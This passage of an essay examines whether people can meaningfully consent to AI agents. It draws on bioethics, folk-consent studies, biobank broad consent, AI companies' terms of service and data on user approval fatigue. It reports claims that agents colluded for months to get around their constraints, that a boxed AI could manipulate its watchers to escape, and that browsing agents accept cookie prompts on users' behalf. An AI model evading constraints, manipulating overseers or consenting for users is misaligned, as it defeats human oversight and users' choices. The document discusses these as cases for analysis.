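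The patients who were wrong may be in a different position from those who were unsure. Keren and Lev (2022), in *Informed Consent, Error and Suspending Ignorance*, distinguish believing something false from knowingly suspending judgement. They keep the traditional idea that disclosure exists to prevent ignorance that undermines autonomy, but argue that these two kinds of ignorance affect autonomy very differently. On that view, the 29% are the main worry. A patient who knows that she doesn't know whether the drug works can allow for that when she decides. A company could likewise do a lot for its users' consent by correcting false confidence, even where it has no facts to replace it with.

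In a 2019 study, Beskow and Weinfurt asked a multidisciplinary panel which facts people must understand before they give samples to a biobank, a store of tissue and data for research. A fact counted as essential if at least 70% of the panel agreed. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants did not understand all the essential facts, even after reviewing them and retaking a test. For several of these facts, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to exclude people who had failed to understand them.

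Millum and Bromwich take this as support for separating what researchers should disclose from what participants must understand. The experts may also have reasoned that little was at stake, since giving samples to a biobank is low-risk. Lowering the standard simply because many people could not meet it would be harder to justify.

### What most people count as consent

Laypeople are often more lenient about consent than any of these philosophers. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), Roseanna Sommers asked American adults to read short stories in which one person lies about something they know is a deal-breaker for another in order to get a "yes", and to rate from 0 to 100 how far the deceived person had consented. The average was 67 for a patient whose surgeon had lied that insurance would cover an ankle operation, and 73 both for buyers whose seller had lied about termites and for a volunteer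 whom an investigator had misled about the purpose of a study. When Sommers repeated five of the stories with a nationally representative sample of about 250 people, most again saw consent in every story.

The participants did not excuse the liars. In one story, a woman refuses to sleep with married men, and a married man tells her he is single. Participants rated her consent at 77 out of 100 and the wrongness of his behaviour at 85.

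Perhaps they meant only that the person had said "yes". To check, Sommers gave 101 people a story about Sophia, who wants her bunion fixed during an ankle operation, but only if her insurance will pay. Half read that the surgeon admitted it would not pay, Sophia refused, and he fixed the bunion anyway while she was unconscious. They rated her consent at 8. The other half read that he lied about the insurance and she agreed. They rated her consent at 42, and thought the surgeon deserved less punishment for operating than the first group did.

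So participants gave the deceived "yes" some moral weight, though this result shows less leniency than the others. A score of 42 is below the midpoint, and when Sommers asked participants to vote as jurors, 60% said that the lying surgeon had committed battery (unlawful touching), compared with 69% for the surgeon who ignored a refusal. The difference was not statistically significant.

Participants saw much less consent when someone used blackmail or alcohol instead of a lie. The subject of the lie also mattered. In an experiment with 152 people, a woman's consent to sex scored 79 if the man had lied about being married, 46 if he had lied about having HIV, and 26 if he was her boyfriend's twin pretending to be her boyfriend. Sommers argues that people think a lie defeats consent when it concerns the essence of the act, but usually not when it concerns something peripheral. *Commonsense Consent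 and Action Representation* (Sommers, 2023) later tested whether "essence" could be measured by how people describe actions, without asking them about consent. One of its two linguistic tests predicted people's judgements of consent.

This differs greatly from Faden and Beauchamp's view. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2021), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, found that laypeople care whether a person has the capacity to decide autonomously, but not whether she used it on that occasion. It also differs greatly from Millum and Bromwich's view, since many of Sommers's participants would probably judge that a person had consented even when the researcher hides risk C.

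Popular opinion does not settle when consent is valid, and Sommers does not claim it does. But people who think they have consented may not complain when someone deceives them. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports that telling consumers about laws against deception changed their view of contracts obtained by fraud, but did not fully remove their sense that the contract was binding. A lack of complaints against a company is therefore weak evidence that its users got what they agreed to.

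### Ana's click

The table applies each account to the risk that a stranger will trick Ana's agent into revealing her email. In one version, the maker gave a clear warning, but Ana skipped it. In the other, the maker knew about the risk but did not mention it.

| Account | Clear warning, which Ana skipped | No warning, though the maker knew |
|---|---|---|
| Faden and Beauchamp | Probably invalid: she does not understand the risk | Probably invalid, for the same reason |
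| Manson and O'Neill | Invalid: the communication failed | Invalid: the maker did not communicate the risk |
| Sreenivasan | Valid, if she knows roughly what the agent does | Invalid: the maker did not take reasonable steps |
| Millum and Bromwich | Valid, if she knows what she is permitting | Invalid, if the warning would have changed her mind |
| Dougherty | Valid only if she can decide well enough without knowing of the risk | Invalid, if the silence explains her click |
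| Taylor | Invalid if the risk is a deal-breaker for her | The same, and her click was not autonomous if the maker hid the risk to get it |

On every account, the maker acts wrongly if it keeps quiet about a risk that matters to Ana. The accounts differ on whether her consent is valid if she skipped the warning. Faden and Beauchamp discuss an exception for people who waive information, but scrolling past a page of terms is a doubtful way to waive it. On Dougherty's account, people can take responsibility for not knowing about minor side effects, but not for being unaware that a major danger exists. A stranger reading years of someone's email is probably a major danger.

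The maker could avoid most of this dispute with little effort. US federal rules for research now require consent forms to open with a short summary of the information most likely to help people decide. A sign-up page could do the same, with one sentence about the email risk where Ana would have to see it.

Even with a better warning about email, her consent would not cover the dossier. Millum and Bromwich point out that a patient who lets a nurse "draw blood" has not agreed to give two pints, because both of them know what the phrase normally means. Similarly, "help with shopping" does not normally include using a doorbell camera to work out which neighbours are away.

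### When the developer knows more than the public

The silent maker in the table hides a single risk, but a developer can also know far more than the public about an entire unreleased model. Suppose the company that made Ana's agent has an internal model much more powerful than the one in her agent, and has found in tests that it is hard to contain. Many staff doubt that the company can release it safely. Some of them think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

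Trouble containing a model in a test is a fact about the model, and the company that ran the test knows it. If the company released the model without telling users, it would be acting like the researcher who hides risk C. Staff fears are not test results, and these staff disagree with one another, but their disagreement might be worth disclosing too, just as a patient would want to know that half the surgical team advised against the operation. Publishing the facts in a technical document might not be enough. Millum and Bromwich compare unexplained jargon to describing a trial in English to someone who speaks only Spanish.

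Before the release, nobody outside has agreed to use the internal model, and the maker's silence about it does not automatically invalidate people's consent to its current products. Dougherty imagines a politician who illegally conceals a donation and then accepts a dinner invitation from a neighbour who would not have invited him had she known. He has wronged the public, but he is not trespassing in her dining room, because the disclosure rule exists to inform voters, not to help people choose guests. Similarly, the public may have a right to know about a dangerous internal model even if that knowledge is irrelevant to whether Ana lets today's agent read her email. But Ana also agreed to future updates. If the maker plans to put the stronger model into her agent, what the maker knows about that model is directly relevant to her choice.

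Companies also raise a difficulty that a lone researcher does not, because an engineer may know about a risk that the people who write the terms never hear about. Millum and Bromwich tie fraudulent disclosure to what the party seeking consent actually knows. On their view, a researcher who carelessly misses a well-known risk breaches a professional duty but does not invalidate the volunteer's consent. Applied to a company, this view would give managers a reason not to ask their engineers about risks. Dougherty's standard works better here because it covers what the party can reasonably be expected to know, including what is in an engineer's unread report and what an obvious test would have shown if the company had run it.

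Even this standard does not make a company responsible for everything that anyone knows. Millum and Bromwich imagine that an acquaintance of the volunteer knows about risk C from an unpublished study that the researcher cannot access. They find it implausible that the researcher ought to have disclosed the risk, or that the volunteer's consent is invalid because she didn't. A developer is in the same position if a hobbyist discovers a new way to trick its agent and tells only his friends. Once he reports it, the developer can tell its users. Risk D is different because nobody has discovered it, so nobody can report it.

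## Agreeing to risks that nobody can yet describe

Some people conclude that Ana can't consent to an AI system at all, even if its maker is completely honest and she reads the terms carefully, because nobody can warn her about dangers like risk D.

### The argument that consent is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued that people can't consent to advanced AI because nobody can explain or predict it, so nobody can comprehend what they would be agreeing to. His *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently" foresee which actions a system will take, even if they know its goals. His proof begins by supposing that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. She could then make the same decisions, so she would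 be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

In an interview on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he explained why this matters for safety. The developer of a tool that schedules flights can check that it never books a flight that leaves after the traveller needs to arrive. Nobody can write a similar check for a system that does new physics, because nobody knows what it will invent.

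Etye Steinberg raises a similar problem without assuming superintelligence. In *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024), he points out that some AI can change how it operates after people have agreed to it, so they can't know when they consent what it will become. He calls this radical ignorance. Ana's agent is a modest example, since by June it ran on a different model and had tools it lacked in January.

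The argument can be set out in three lines:

1. A person validly consents to something only if she knows what she is agreeing to.
2. Nobody can know in advance what an advanced AI system will do.
3. So nobody can validly consent to an advanced AI system.

The argument depends on what "know" means. If it means knowing every important thing the system will do, the claim about AI is probably true, but the claim about consent is far too demanding. A client can consent to being represented without knowing which arguments her lawyer will make, and she hires him because he knows more law than she does. If "know" means having a rough idea of how well or badly things could turn out, the claim about consent is plausible, but Yampolskiy's proof doesn't support the claim about AI. Yampolskiy accepts that people can make better-than-random statistical predictions about intelligent systems. The developers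 of AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, did not know what moves it would choose, but they expected it to play to win, and it won.

The weakest premise is that consent requires knowledge, at least when that requirement is read strictly. But the chess and Go programs offer only limited reassurance. Their developers could accept not knowing which moves the programs would make because the worst possible result was a lost game.

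Yampolskiy's own forecasts are also in some tension with the argument. He thinks building superintelligence would almost certainly end in disaster. If he is right, people already know the most important fact about it, and they should refuse because it is dangerous, even without knowing how the disaster would happen.

Not knowing how a system works is different from not knowing its risks. Some medical AI is a "black box", so even the doctor can't fully explain how it reaches a diagnosis. University of Richmond's *Can AI Be Your Doctor* (2025) describes work by the philosopher Sam Director on whether patients can consent to its use. Another essay, *Can AI Respect Patient Autonomy?*, argues that a black box does not necessarily withhold the information that consent requires. That seems right if the hospital has good records of how often the system makes mistakes, because a patient can then know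 the odds of a wrong diagnosis without knowing how the software works. Not understanding the mechanism is a problem for consent mainly when it keeps people from knowing what results to expect.

### Radium in 1900

Dougherty imagines two patients who each receive an enema containing radioactive radium. In 1900, a researcher tells his patient about every risk he knows of, but he doesn't know that radioactivity is dangerous. In 2000, another researcher knows about the danger but doesn't tell his patient. Only the second patient can complain that the researcher's silence invalidated his consent, because the first researcher had no duty to disclose a danger that nobody had discovered.

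This means the 1900 researcher hid nothing, but his patient was still badly placed to decide. Dougherty's Absolute Position Principle ruled out relying on the trapped refugee's thumbs-up, but it doesn't rule out relying on this patient's agreement. It applies only to someone who knows that the other person is badly placed to choose, and the 1900 researcher believed that his patient had all the relevant information.

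Suppose a third researcher, in 1905, has heard that radium burned people who carried it in their pockets. He suspects it could do worse inside the body, but he has no idea what. If he says nothing, he withholds something his patient would want to know. If he admits that there may be serious harms he can't describe, he is being honest, but he has good reason to doubt that his patient can make a sensible decision. This puts him in much the same position as the medic.

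AI developers resemble the 1905 researcher more than the 1900 one, because they have repeatedly seen their systems do things nobody had predicted. This gives them plenty of reason to expect more surprises, so "We told users everything we knew" is a weaker defence for them than for someone who had no reason to expect any.

The researcher who worries ends up with a weaker permission than the one who doesn't. This may seem unfair, but the worried researcher can run tests on animals first, start with a tiny dose, or wait.

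### Agreeing to be surprised

People sometimes agree to things without knowing what they are. In another of Dougherty's examples, one friend asks another whether he may do something to her as a surprise, and she says yes. If he then punches her, she can reasonably complain that this wasn't what she had in mind. She agreed to a range of possible surprises, and they both roughly understood its limits.

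Dougherty then considers a harder version of the example, in which the friend strokes a tendon in her forearm in a way that makes her fingers curl up, and she had no idea that anyone could do this. He leans towards thinking she didn't consent, because she could not have conceived of what she was permitting, but he finds the question finely balanced. What the friend did might still be permissible, because she wanted a new experience and got one.

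When Ana accepted terms that allowed for "new features", she agreed to some kinds of surprise. A better way of sorting her email would fall within the range of changes that she and the maker both had in mind, but a dossier on her neighbours seems to fall outside it.

The friend knows what the surprise is and can make sure it's harmless, so Ana can rely on his judgement without knowing what he is planning. The agent's maker will be as surprised as she is, so its good intentions can't reassure her in the same way.

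### Accepting a risk without understanding it

Dougherty's Assumed Risk Principle comes closest to defending consent to unknown harms. It lets a patient accept some risks that he has tried and failed to understand. One objection is that nobody can accept a risk they don't know about. For example, a novice scuba diver who doesn't know that water pressure increases with depth can't accept the dangers of pressure. Dougherty replies that people can know about a risk in a less specific way. A patient who can't follow an explanation of an operation's side effects may still know that minor ones are likely, and knowing roughly how likely and how bad they are may be enough for him to accept the risk.

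The principle covers facts that the doctor knows and the patient doesn't grasp. Extending it to facts that nobody knows is reasonable, because the patient's position is the same in both cases, but then nobody can vouch for the estimate of the risk. A doctor who says that the side effects are minor knows what they are, while a developer who says that the unknown effects of its next model are minor must be relying on something other than knowledge of those effects.

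For a product like Ana's agent, experience can be some guide to the risks. A maker that had found little serious harm in the records of many past sessions could truthfully tell customers to expect some surprises, most of which will waste their time and a few of which may expose somebody's data. But such records include only the harms that somebody noticed. Yampolskiy makes this point about an incident he described to The Great Simplification. By his account, thousands of OpenAI agents worked together for four months to get around their constraints before people found out. An update to the product can also make the records out of date.

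For the most advanced systems, estimates of the danger differ so much that they hardly help anyone decide. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, engineers who build leading AI systems tend to put the chance of human-level AI killing everyone at 1–20%. Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99% or more. Suppose a person values the benefits of AI at *B* if things go well and counts the catastrophe as a loss of *L*. If the catastrophe has probability *p*, the standard method tells her to accept the gamble when

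(1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*, or equivalently *L*/*B* < (1 − *p*)/*p*.

At 1%, she should accept if the catastrophe is less than 99 times as bad as the benefits are good. At 20%, she should accept only if it is less than 4 times as bad. At 99.99%, the benefits would have to be more than 9,999 times as large as the loss. If she thinks the catastrophe would be 50 times as bad, she should accept at the bottom of the engineers' range and refuse at the top. A company should be honest with her that the experts disagree, but this doesn't give her even a rough idea of the risk she is taking.

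Doctors improve their estimates of risk by watching what happens to earlier patients, but nobody could learn this way from a catastrophe that left no survivors. Yampolskiy told the Lex Fridman Podcast that someone whose account is hacked gets a new password and carries on, but with existential risks "you only get one chance".

### Letting institutions do some of the work

Steinberg thinks that the impossibility argument proves too much. He notes that radical ignorance also occurs outside AI, in settings where people seem able to give informed consent. He explains that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed under institutional conditions that protect autonomy. Nobody can give Ana the missing facts, but if he is right, changing the institutional conditions under which she chooses may make her consent valid.

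Consent to unknown risks could work as it does in medicine. A patient who starts treatment for a long illness can't know how the disease will develop or what her doctors will suggest next year. But her first consent commits her to rather little, because her doctors owe her a duty of care throughout and have to ask again before each new procedure, and she can complain to a body that can stop them practising.

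Ana clicked to accept terms that the maker wrote for itself. An independent body could require the maker to ask her again before the agent gained access to a new kind of data, such as footage from her doorbell. It could also require limits, such as a spending cap of $200 a month. Ana would then know the most the agent could cost her without having to predict what it would buy. A limit of this kind supplies the rough size that Dougherty asks for.

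Taylor's view of ignorance is a problem for this approach. If ignorance undermines consent but leaves autonomy intact, an institution that protects autonomy is protecting the wrong thing. Suppose Ana would never have signed up if she had known the agent would spy on her neighbours. However well the institution safeguarded her freedom to decide, she did not consent to the spying. Steinberg could answer that a good institution would forbid the agent to do things that many users would find intolerable. That is a good answer, but it relies on the ban and has little to do with Ana's autonomy.

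Levinson and Pozen are more cautious about repairs of this sort. They separate legal strategies that shore up consent from those that accommodate its failure, and they leave open whether the two together are enough to protect vulnerable people. Asking Ana again about the doorbell would shore up her consent. Having a regulator decide for her which updates were safe would accommodate its failure, even if the maker still displayed an "accept" button.

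Limits also become less dependable as systems become more capable. Researchers have long proposed "boxing" a dangerous AI system, which means running it in an isolated environment while they study it. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that this gives researchers more time but can't work forever, because a clever enough system could manipulate the people watching it through whatever output it is allowed. He added that a system may now be dangerous while its developer is still testing it. If so, an institution that intervenes when users are asked to agree would be too late.

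### Blood samples and future studies

Biobanks have dealt with a version of Ana's problem for decades. People who give blood to a biobank can't know which studies will use it, because scientists haven't thought of most of those studies yet. Many biobanks therefore ask for broad consent, which is consent to a category of future research under stated rules of oversight.

Critics say that donors can't decide autonomously without details of the particular studies. The bioethicist Mark Sheehan replied in *Can Broad Consent Be Informed Consent?* (2011) that different kinds of choice need different information. A diner who asks a friend to order for her has chosen to let the friend decide, so she needs to know something about her friend's judgement but nothing about the menu. Likewise, a donor needs to know who will choose the studies and under what rules.

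Christine Grady and colleagues reported the conclusions of a workshop in *Broad Consent for Research With Biological Samples* (2015). They found broad consent acceptable if it came with a process for overseeing and approving later research and, where feasible, continuing communication with donors. An AI company could meet the communication requirement with an informative newsletter. Oversight would be harder, because somebody outside the company would need the power to refuse approval.

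Some people prefer dynamic consent, which asks donors about every new study through a website or an app. Hugging Face's *Can AI Be Consentful?* proposes something similar for personal data in AI, with permissions that change as a system's capabilities do. In *Broad Consent Versus Dynamic Consent in Biobank Research*, Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg (2013) still considered broad consent a good solution for biobanks. They worried that dynamic consent would turn ethical review into a job for individual donors. The same worry applies to Ana, who would probably click through a request at every update just as she clicked through the original terms. She would be more likely to notice a single request made just before the agent first used a camera.

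The Personal Genome Project, which began at Harvard University, goes further than ordinary broad consent. Under its "open consent", volunteers put their genetic and health data on the internet with no promise of anonymity. Before joining, they must pass a test on genetics and the project's risks. The consent form states that no list of the risks can be complete, and it includes some far-fetched ones, such as a stranger copying a volunteer's DNA and planting it at a crime scene. An AI company could easily be as open about unknown risks, but it would be less willing to require a test, because it would lose the customers who failed.

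Broad consent works best when the donor and the researcher have the same category in mind. In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood to researchers at Arizona State University. Many of them believed it was for diabetes research, but the consent form used much broader language. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the ancient migrations of the tribe's ancestors, which some members found deeply offensive. The university settled with the tribe in 2010. The phrase "new features" in Ana's terms could cause a similar misunderstanding.

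A more basic problem with the comparison to AI is that new uses arise differently. Every new use of a blood sample starts with a scientist's proposal, which a committee can reject before anyone uses the sample. Nobody proposed the dossier on Ben's street, and a committee could have reviewed and approved the model, the payment tool and the camera tool one at a time without learning what they would do together.

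The worst outcomes also differ. A biobank can leak a donor's genetic data or allow a study that she finds repugnant. The harm may also reach her relatives, who share some of her DNA, and the Havasupai case shows that it can reach a whole community. These are serious wrongs, but a study of stored blood will not kill all the donors. The risks of a shopping agent with firm limits are perhaps of similar size, and broad consent is a reasonable model for the user's own share of them. It is a poor model for a system that might help somebody make a biological weapon, because most of the potential victims would not be users. Green (2023) makes a similar point about self-driving cars in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, noting that the bystanders they hit are not asked to sign a consent form beforehand.

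### Experiences that change the person

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes another way of not knowing what one is choosing. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, and some change what people care about. Her best-known example, becoming a parent, can do both. Someone deciding whether to have a child may know the possible outcomes and even their odds. But according to Paul, she can't assign a value *u* to each outcome, because she doesn't know what being a parent will be like for her. It is also unclear whether she should use the values she has now or those she will have afterwards.

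Consent to unknown risks is already a practical question in psychedelic therapy, because some patients come out of a session with a changed outlook on life. Jacobs (2023) argued that patients can't give informed consent to the treatment because they can't tell beforehand whether it fits their values. In *Autonomy Under Ignorance*, Fyfe and Lanphier (2025) discuss Daniel Villiger's opposing argument that consent can remain valid even when nobody can remove the patient's ignorance.

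Villiger's side has the stronger arguments. A patient can understand that a drug may change her outlook even if she can't imagine the change, and her doctor can tell her so. People can also work out part of what a new experience will be like from experiences they have already had. For example, many people who feel that one of their legs does not belong to them, and want it amputated, practise living without it by tying it up and using crutches or a wheelchair. And if doctors refused a treatment because patients couldn't imagine its effects, they would be taking the decision away from patients in order to protect their right to decide. Transformative choices are also less different from ordinary ones than they look, since Mathony and Messerli found in 2022 that people are about equally bad at predicting their feelings about both kinds of experience.

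Low rates of regret after a treatment do not prove that patients understood it, because the treatment may have changed them into people who approve of it. Similarly, Ana may be delighted with her AI agent after a year partly because she has got used to it, so her satisfaction would be weak evidence that she knew what she was agreeing to in January.

But other people already know a good deal about what the psychedelic patient is agreeing to. Earlier patients can describe their sessions, and researchers running trials record how often things go badly wrong. A therapist can screen out people at special risk, choose the dose and stay until the drug wears off. The patient can therefore learn roughly how likely and how bad the harms are, which is what the Assumed Risk Principle requires. Nobody can yet tell Ana this about the next generation of AI models. She doesn't know how likely the outcomes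 are, what some of them are, or how she would feel about them.

The patient also takes the drug herself, although her family has to live with the results, whereas advanced AI could transform the lives of people who never use it. Yampolskiy told the Lex Fridman Podcast that machines able to do every job could, within a generation, overturn everything society is built on and leave people without the work that gives their lives meaning. Yet he doubts they would be bored, and in his interview with The Great Simplification he pointed to retired people, who socialise and go fishing. Ben might love that life or hate it, and he can't find out from anyone who has lived through such a change. So far, nobody has asked him whether he wants to try it.

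## What users agree to in practice

The agent's maker at least asked for Ana's consent. The terms she scrolled past are imaginary, but the real terms that leading AI companies publish closely resemble one another.

### The contracts

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply in the United States but not in most of Europe, users accept that answers may be wrong because of "the probabilistic nature of machine learning" and that they use them at their own risk. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) covers its Claude models' actions as well as their answers, and warns that those actions may not "operate as you intended". Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) gives the most concrete warning, that the Gemini assistant may unexpectedly buy things or share a user's data with third parties.

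The table also includes the companies' rules on changes, agents and liability, such as those in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) and the American version of Google's *Terms of Service* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 30 days' notice of changes to the terms that materially harm the user; other changes apply once posted | May change the service at any time without notice | Reasonable notice of material changes that harm the user's use of a service, except in urgent cases |
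| What an agent does | User is responsible for its actions and purchases, and for overseeing it | User is responsible for all its actions | User should supervise it closely and interrupt if needed |
| Most the company will pay | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is more | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is more | $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is more |

The limits on payment apply only as far as the law allows, and Google does not apply its limit to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. They cap the company's losses, whereas Ana needs a cap on her agent's spending so that she knows the most she could lose.

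OpenAI and Anthropic both promise 30 days' notice before they raise the price of a subscription, but neither promises notice before putting a more capable model into the product. Companies can ask users again when they want new permission. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) describes a pop-up in which the company asked existing users whether it could use their conversations to improve future models, and gave them until 8 October to accept the new terms. Ana's provider could have used a similar pop-up to ask for her consent before her agent first used a camera.

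If the maker of Ana's agent had used contracts like these, Ana could have been in breach of contract over a dossier she never requested, because she is responsible for what her agent does. OpenAI forbids customers to use output about a person to make insurance decisions about them, and its service terms forbid using its image tools to infer private information about anyone. Under Anthropic's terms, Ana would also have agreed to cover the company's losses and legal fees if someone sued it over the agent's actions. If Ben had sued, the company could have tried to make Ana pay, though a court might not have allowed it. OpenAI and Google ask for this kind of protection only from businesses and other organisations.

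Loyal Agents' *Express disclaimer* compares consumer terms from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and finds that all four implicitly allocate risk in much the same way, whether or not the customer pays. It finds no clause in Anthropic's terms that expressly makes the company a fiduciary, meaning someone with a legal duty of loyalty to a client. A client can leave the arguments to her lawyer partly because the lawyer has this duty.

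### Who reads them

Google admits at the top of its terms that "it's tempting to skip" them. Levinson and Pozen cite an experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch in which people signed up for a fictitious social network. The terms required them to give up their firstborn child as payment, and 98% did not notice.

Lawyers have long known that customers don't read standard forms. In 1960, the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn wrote that customers do not assent to the particular clauses. He thought the law should instead recognise their "blanket assent" to any terms that are not unreasonable or indecent. The American Law Institute took a similar view of online forms in its 2024 restatement of consumer contract law, which Levinson and Pozen quote. According to the restatement, people who click "I Accept" show at most that they realise they are accepting some terms, not that they know what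 those terms are.

Blanket assent is a little like the broad consent that donors give to a biobank, but a biobank's committee reviews each study before it starts, while a court reviews an unfair term only after somebody sues. Many of OpenAI's customers would not reach court, because its terms send most disputes to private arbitration and ban class actions. Customers who find the arbitration opt-out in the terms can use it within 30 days of opening an account.

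But reading the terms would help Ana less than one might expect. She would learn that the agent can make mistakes and that, as Anthropic puts it, the services are "novel and will change". These warnings are honest, but she still wouldn't know how bad the surprises could be or how often to expect them. Skipping the terms matters most for dangers the maker knows about, such as a stranger tricking the agent into revealing her email.

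### Approving an agent one step at a time

An agent can also ask for permission as it works. This looks like a good way to handle uncertainty, because Ana would not have to predict in January what the agent will try to do in June.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stopped paying close attention to what they approved. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure doesn't show that users fail to check them.

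Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through, a single permission request showed each tester a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but didn't know what the test was about. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

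The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated check that replaces most approval requests and blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, real users would have to be several times more careful than the testers for step-by-step approval to offer much protection.

Anthropic made the automated check the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. This is an improvement if the purpose of asking users is to protect them, but it gives them less control, because they now make one decision to let software make the rest. That decision can be reasonable, provided they know how reliable the software's decisions are.

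The experiment also makes the contracts look unrealistic. Anthropic tells consumers not to rely on Claude's actions without independently confirming their accuracy, and OpenAI makes users responsible for reviewing what their agents do. Yet most of the testers approved a dangerous command that they could see.

People do engage with some requests. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole job, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of these rejections presumably concern the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that users are reading the plans. Ana could easily have judged a plan to use her doorbell footage to find out when her neighbours were away, but she would probably have approved a request to open a video file.

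Some agents answer permission requests themselves. In *Invisible Consent*, Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026) sent browsing agents to mock websites that asked visitors to accept tracking cookies. The agents tended to accept because that was the easiest way to continue the task. A user whose agent does this may never learn that the website asked for consent.

### Scope, time and the autonomy trap

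Giada Pistilli and Bruna Trevelin of the AI company Hugging Face identify three problems with consent to AI. They write mainly about personal data, so not everything they say applies to a system's capabilities.

The scope problem, as they call it, is that people can't foresee everything a system will produce from their data. For example, a voice actor may let a company use his recordings for audiobooks, but the resulting model could also imitate him endorsing a politician. The temporality problem is that people can't effectively withdraw their consent later. Removing the influence of someone's data from a trained model generally means training it again, and even that may not remove all of it. The autonomy trap is that people can use their control over their data in ways that leave them with less control. People who share their financial histories, for instance, help build lending systems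 that may later deny them credit or housing.

The scope problem extends most easily to capabilities. Pistilli and Trevelin recall how the retailer Target used purchases such as vitamins and unscented products to work out which customers were pregnant. One father learned of his teenage daughter's pregnancy after the company sent her advertisements for baby goods. Ana's agent made a similar inference about which houses were empty, but nobody had set out to find them, whereas Target was looking for pregnant customers.

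The temporality problem applies here only in part. Ana can cancel her subscription, which stops the agent from doing anything new for her, so she is better placed than someone whose data is already in a model. But cancelling won't get the dossier back from the insurer.

The autonomy trap is the least convincing of the three, because plenty of valid agreements, such as a 25-year mortgage, limit what people can do later. The borrower who shared her financial history has a complaint mainly because she couldn't have known how lenders would use it, which is the scope problem again. There may be a more serious trap at the level of society. If most people freely agreed to let agents buy their insurance, insurers might stop offering good prices to customers who apply by hand, making it expensive for anyone else to refuse.

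### Whether people can refuse

Kane (2026) argues in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* that the technology industry's insistence on an AI-filled future has pushed people to join in for fear of being left behind. Kane considers many of the ways to opt out false choices. Someone can turn off location tracking on a social network, but her ride-hailing app will still track her location, and giving up her smartphone could cut her off from her community.

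Fear of being left behind is not coercion in the usual sense, because nobody is making a threat. Ana could have gone on booking her own appointments. An employer who tells a clerk to use an AI agent or lose her job is making a threat, but not necessarily a wrongful one. A firm doesn't need each clerk's permission to change its spreadsheet software. An agent that reads a clerk's messages and reports on them to her manager is harder to justify this way. Pupils and benefit claimants have even less choice, since a pupil can't easily change schools over software and a claimant usually has no other office to go to.

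AI companies largely leave the problem of consent to their institutional customers. OpenAI makes organisations responsible for obtaining "all necessary consents" from the people who use its business and education products, so employers and schools have to ask for consent from people they have power over. Administrators of some of these products may be able to read, share and delete what users write. An employer can also gain control of a personal account, after notice, if the user opened it with a work email address.

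Some people do refuse. Kane mentions white-collar workers who resist AI, people who hold phone-free gatherings, and California ride-hailing drivers who are organising against self-driving cars. These examples don't show what people lose by refusing, or how many employers, schools and public services require people to use AI. Opting out individually also wouldn't solve the drivers' problem, because self-driving cars could still take their passengers.

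Attachment can also make refusal harder. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company behind the companion chatbot Replika removed its erotic conversations in 2023. Users were so upset that the company posted suicide prevention information. It later restored the feature for people who had been using the chatbot before the change. The paper is mainly about physical robots, which tend to affect people more strongly than characters on a screen. But the Replika case shows that the choice AI companies' terms usually offer, to stop using the service if you don't like the changes, can be painful.

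### Why stricter consent rules usually fail

Laws can set stricter standards for consent. The European Union's data protection law, for example, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and lets people withdraw it at any time. Levinson and Pozen argue that reforms of this kind usually disappoint. Disclosure rules often give people too little information, too much, or the wrong kind. More importantly, they leave the company with the power to write the terms and design the screen, and the customer may have no good alternative.

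Lawmakers could instead accept poor consent as good enough, which is roughly what courts do when they enforce contracts nobody has read. Or they could rely less on consent and ban certain terms or practices. Levinson and Pozen think the case for relying on consent is weakest where consent mainly serves another goal, such as protecting people, and keeps failing to achieve it. They suggest data privacy may be such an area.

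They prefer to change the conditions in which people agree, for instance by limiting the market power of large technology companies or helping weaker parties bargain together. This has a drawback, which they call a "consent–consent tradeoff". A union can get its members a better deal than they could get alone, but it also binds members who would have chosen something different.

Levinson and Pozen's diagnosis fits the contracts well but unforeseen capabilities less well. A union of AI users might get the $100 liability cap raised, but more bargaining power would not have helped either side foresee the dossier. A better liability clause would still be worth having, because Ana needs less foresight if the company pays for harm the agent unexpectedly causes.

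*Troubleshooting AI and Consent* (2020) is more hopeful and finds that meaningful consent is viable in AI "within a particular digital landscape". This finding is compatible with much of what Levinson and Pozen say, since they also think the surroundings matter more than the form.

### In defence of the unread contract

Some scholars think unread contracts work tolerably well. According to Levinson and Pozen, these scholars argue that there is limited evidence that many firms abuse their terms, that firms face market pressure to offer terms customers like, and that stricter regulation has drawbacks. On this view, people who say they value privacy but give it up for a free service may not value it very much.

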